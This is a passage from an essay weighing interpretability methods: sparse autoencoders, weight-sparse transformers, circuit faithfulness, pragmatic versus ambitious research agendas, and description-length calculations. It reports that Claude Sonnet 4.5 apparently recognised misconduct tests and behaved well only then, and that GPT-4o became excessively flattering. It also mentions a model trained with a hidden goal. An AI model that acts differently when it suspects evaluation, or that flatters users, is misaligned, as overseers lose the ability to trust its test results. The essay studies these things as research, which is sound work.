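Sam Marks, who had helped to develop an earlier method that uses autoencoders, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not have beaten the linear probe, because he saw no strong reason to expect detectors to generalise better when they depend on few concepts. In the same discussion, another commenter pointed out that a model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the one the examples define. A dictionary that captured the model's concept correctly would then do worse at predicting people's labels. The commenter suggested testing whether dictionary entries predict what the model will do, such as refuse a request.

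That would be a fairer test of whether the entries describe the network. But Smith and colleagues were asking whether autoencoders are useful in practice, and they acknowledged that harmful intent might not be a single concept in the model. For that purpose, it matters little whether the dictionary missed the concept or the model never had it.

*Position* (2025) urges researchers to use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, and argues that the negative results concern concepts people had already chosen. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so nobody can train one for a concept they haven't thought of. Marks sees more value in a related use, which is removing a known concept when people have no examples that isolate it. He and his colleagues had used autoencoder features to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too,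 and he accepts that this made the demonstration less impressive.

These defences set a much lower standard for the method than its early supporters did. A participant in the discussion compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which can sort data into helpful groups even if the groups don't correspond to anything real. Marks agreed and said he had always treated autoencoders this way. On this view, a researcher can use a sparse dictionary to find ideas to test without believing that its entries are the network's real parts.

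*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studies the effects that features have later in the network, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tries to make one common sparse autoencoder design more reliable. Successors called transcoders imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reproducing the network's state at one point. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favours them, and Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million transcoder units to trace addition in Claude. Training a transcoder also favours explanations with few active parts. Korznikov and colleagues note that their comparison with random dictionaries would work for transcoders too, but they have not run it.

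## How much weight researchers propose to give elegance

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation with fewer parts. Interpretability researchers similarly disagree about how much their whole field should value simplicity. Some count simplicity as evidence that an explanation is true. Others would train networks that have simple explanations, judge explanations by what people can do with them, or stop looking for small mechanisms.

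### Simplicity as a sign of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to replace personal preference with explicit criteria. They point out that two teams gave incompatible explanations of networks that compose permutations, and that without such criteria a researcher can only suspend judgement or follow a subjective preference. Their framework collects fourteen properties of good explanations from the philosophy of science. They think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most for choosing between explanations. An explanation is fruitful if it gives a high probability to observations that nobody had made when it was devised.

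The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. One could replace Demeter with another god and make the same predictions. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, stops working if one changes its details, and it correctly implies that Australia has winter when Greece has summer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

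log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) measures the complexity of E. "Local" means that no small edit to the explanation raises the result. If k(E) is the number of bits needed to state E, this is the total description length with its sign reversed. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small edit makes the total description shorter.

This definition sets how much accuracy must improve to justify a more complex explanation, because each extra bit of explanation has to save more than one bit of corrections. But an explanation can be hard to vary and still be false. The comma-free code, for example, was false even though it had nothing to adjust and gave exactly the right number of amino acids.

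Ayonrinde and Jaburi mostly assume that these properties indicate truth. They define an explanatory virtue as a reliable indicator of truth, so in calling simplicity a virtue they already assume that it is evidence of truth. They "hope the reader may agree", and refer to a book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the argument. Accuracy and sharp predictions that come true need little defence as virtues, because both raise an explanation's probability by Bayes's rule, but simplicity does need an argument.

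Their examples don't supply one. They say that the planets move in ellipses in the Copernican system, and prefer it to Ptolemy's because it is simpler. But the ellipses were Kepler's, and by Gingerich's count Copernicus used more circles than Ptolemy. Their other example, conspiracy theories, is better. These theories often connect many odd facts, so they score well on unification, but they need complicated additions to explain away contrary evidence. This is a good reason not to trust unification alone. However, each addition also makes the theory less probable in the ordinary way, because it is one more thing that has to be true.

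Like Swinburne's principle, the framework favours the more virtuous explanation only when all else is equal, so it is more cautious than its language about truth suggests.

### Training networks to be simple

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks researchers should aim for simple explanations, provided they stay faithful. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, he argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger often reveals at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

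Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a model completes sentences about one person giving something to another, and they left out the MLPs. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (small parts of attention heads). But the team found these circuits in networks it had trained to have simple circuits, and Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder.

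Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks to a fixed standard. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or dense, networks that predicted code equally well.

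One of these circuits determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records which kind it is. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies its kind from the second neuron. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

A second circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. It did, and dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Because the prediction could have failed, this is the best evidence that a neat account of a specially made network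 can reveal something about ordinary ones. It isn't conclusive, since a dense network might have trouble with long lists for some other reason.

They also trained sparse networks alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one sparse network, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense network. The dense network then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on how lines of code end had a weaker effect.

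Other results suggest that sparse training makes networks tidier and doesn't just reveal a tidiness that ordinary networks share. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write short rules for when a single weight matters. They asked it for "coverage over the affected contexts rather than elegance". They tested each rule by switching the weight off except where the rule applied. A rule passed if it preserved at least 75% of the weight's effect, its opposite preserved at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text. In one of Gao and colleagues' networks, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed on new text. In a pair of networks with the same design, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. Even in the sparse networks, most nonzero weights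 had no short rule that reliably passed.

The small circuits may also misdescribe the sparse networks. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits, then gave the search method a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same words about a girl. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the network had no reason to learn it. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

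In another test, the network had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right pronoun matches the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times using only sentences in which the two people were of different sexes. Many of the resulting circuits were small and accurate on those sentences, but they worked by picking the opposite of the second person's sex. This wasn't what the original network was doing, because it was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, while these circuits failed almost completely.

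Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues replace discarded activations with their average, but Drori also departed from this by using zero, because it gave smaller circuits. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits needed about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. In the discussion, another researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded parts to switch off, and accepting a circuit only if it works whatever the adversary chooses.

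Similar problems affect tools for ordinary networks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) used a toy network with a known mechanism. A transcoder that spans several layers could turn a multi-step process into a sum of one-step processes, which matched the network's behaviour but hid how it worked. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that ordinary MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, so dense networks may have smaller circuits than people thought.

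Sparse networks are therefore a good source of hypotheses about ordinary ones, but each hypothesis has to be tested in the ordinary network. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train the most capable models this way, because a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of similar ability. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* goes further, calling full understanding unattainable because a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network before being sure of any answer. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he can devise.

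### Success at practical tasks

Neel Nanda's group at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the group recommends choosing a "proxy task" that stands in for a more distant goal and gives measurable feedback. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, but warns that "being intellectually satisfying isn't the same as being important".

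Its main example is Anthropic's audit of its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing tests of misconduct, apparently because it often recognised them as tests. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal state associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers understood little about what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

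The group draws a similar lesson from its disappointing work on sparse autoencoders, saying it learned far more from testing them on tasks than from making them more accurate. It would also judge ambitious reverse-engineering, which it calls one bet among several, by practical results.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, objects that understanding a model is different from improving a score. If researchers continue only the projects that improve a score, they will drop work that reveals how a model computes but doesn't beat simpler methods. Yogesh's example is a tool from Anthropic that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. By Anthropic's own account, nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the tool could describe something that isn't there.

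In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, the 8% misconduct rate might be how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or subtracting the direction might have caused some of the misconduct. The researchers acknowledge that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty in this kind of work. A higher or lower rate wouldn't settle which explanation is right, but knowing more about what the direction does might.

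The group replies that a proxy task can itself be a test of understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. Researchers can also derive a prediction from an explanation and check it, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. The group's reply answers much of Yogesh's objection, but only for groups that choose such tasks.

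The group also warns against optimising a task too hard. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly agrees with the group, considers over-optimising the main risk in the group's approach. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worries instead that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so.

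### The case for higher-level methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) attacks elegance most directly. They borrow an old distinction between "neats", who like clean formal theories, and "scruffies", who accept messy approaches if they work. They think mechanistic interpretability attracts researchers with "neat aesthetic tastes" more than it offers a plausible prospect of results.

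Hendrycks and Hiscott argue mainly from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, perhaps a billionth as much. If such a short explanation were enough, people could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. Compression also loses the unusual cases, where Hendrycks and Hiscott think risks often arise. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions.

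Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. For example, researchers spent months finding components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would start instead with patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules. Researchers can use such patterns to detect or strengthen characteristics such as honesty. This approach is called representation engineering, and Hendrycks helped develop it.

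A taste for neat theories may explain why people chose the field, but it doesn't show that their theories are false. The argument from size is strong against anyone who hopes to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against a long explanation that people consult a part at a time, or a short explanation of a single task. Higher-level methods can be very neat too. A single direction for honesty is a simpler account than most circuits, and it could miss unusual cases just as easily. Still, the audit of Sonnet 4.5 supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on one point, because researchers got a useful result from one such direction without tracing a circuit.

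Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic work is reductionist. In biology, mechanisms exist at the level of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. This is correct, so representation engineering could contribute to a mechanistic explanation. But it doesn't address the complaint that researchers have spent too much effort on the lowest levels.

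In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers general scepticism about the field. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without being discouraged, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Being able to inspect every part of a network does make experiments easier, but nobody designed the algorithm it learns.

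His reply about results is stronger. He lists cases in which studying the inside of networks led to better networks, beginning with an image classifier in 2013, but he concedes that he has no success story on safety. When an update made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding a circuit. The audit of Sonnet 4.5, which came after he wrote this, is closer to the kind of success he wanted.

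### An illustration in bits

Description length can be used to calculate exactly how much accuracy an elegant explanation can give up, which none of these positions specifies. The Pizza algorithm for modular addition illustrates this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a network's embedding, the Clock formula explained 75.41% of the variance in the network's 205,379 logits (59 for each of 3,481 pairs of numbers). The Pizza formula, which has an extra factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, explained 99.18%.

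Suppose that someone sends a colleague one of the formulas and then the corrections needed to recover every logit. Assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that both sets of corrections use the same fine precision and an efficient code. The number of bits per correction is then a constant plus half the base-2 logarithm of the error variance. Using the Pizza formula therefore saves

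½ log₂(0.2459 / 0.0082) ≈ 2.45 bits per logit,

or about 504,000 bits in total. The extra factor takes about 14 symbols to write, which is 112 bits at 8 bits per symbol. It repays its cost after about 46 logits, fewer than the network produces for a single pair of numbers. The Clock formula is the shorter of the two, but by this measure it is a much worse explanation of this network. It isn't hard to vary either, because one small edit improves it so much.

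The errors are not independent here, because the Clock formula's errors depend on the difference between the two numbers. Someone who noticed this without thinking of the Pizza formula could add a table of 30 multipliers to the Clock formula, one for each possible distance between the numbers. At 16 bits each, the multipliers would take 480 bits and fit about as well as the Pizza formula. Nearly all of the saving comes from recognising that the difference matters. Writing the multipliers as one neat factor saves only about another 370 bits.

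The result also applies only to the network with one circle. For a network's complete logits, Yip and colleagues report figures of 98% for the Clock formula and 86% for the Pizza formula, which favours the Clock formula by about 1.4 bits per logit.

A long list of heuristics has to save more bits than it takes to write. For N logits, it repays its length only if

N × ½ log₂(unexplained variance before / unexplained variance after) > length of the list in bits.

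Suppose a researcher adds 200 partial rules of 50 characters each to the Pizza formula for the one-circle network. The list takes 80,000 bits, so it has to save about 0.39 bits per logit to be worth including. The researcher should leave it out if it raises the variance explained from 99.18% to only 99.4%, which would save about 46,000 bits, but include it if it raises the figure to 99.6%, which would save about 106,000.

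With only 100 pairs of numbers, the same list would need to save 13.6 bits per logit, which is practically impossible. This network has at most 3,481 pairs, so some lists could never save enough bits here to make up for their length, although they might in a language model.

### When rare failures matter most

Description length counts every bit equally, so it suits a researcher who wants to describe typical behaviour. Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000, and a rule of 50 characters, or 400 bits, identifies exactly those inputs. Without the rule, recording the failures takes about 14.7 bits each, so the rule shortens the total description only after about 27 failures, or roughly 270,000 inputs. A researcher minimizing description length over 10,000 inputs with one failure would leave the rule out. This may be reasonable if the failure is a wrong sum, but not if the model deletes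 someone's files.

One solution is to weight errors by the harm they do. If missing a failure counts as 1,000 times worse than an ordinary error, one failure counts for about 14,700 bits, which easily justifies including the rule. But the weight is a judgement about consequences, not evidence that the rule is true. Many different rules of 50 characters would fit a single failure, so the researcher has to test each rule on new inputs where it predicts a failure.

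The extra factor in the Pizza formula can help researchers look for failures. With only one circle, the network that Zhong and colleagues studied got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the numbers. The Clock formula gives the right answer the same lead for every pair, so it doesn't predict that some pairs will be more prone to failure. The Pizza formula's factor falls below 0.03 for 118 of the 3,481 pairs, which a researcher could test first.

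*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, wants to use explanations to verify that a network won't behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. It proposes that, for rare events, researchers first find the best explanation of the model's overall performance, then adjust it to focus on the unusual inputs where a failure might occur. The best explanation for estimating the risk could then be longer than the best explanation of typical behaviour.

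Practical tasks need a similar adjustment. On the model that fails once in 10,000 inputs, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly allow for this in their scoring guide, which gives the highest mark for fruitfulness only when a method rewards explanations that predict new phenomena, even on test data chosen to make them fail.
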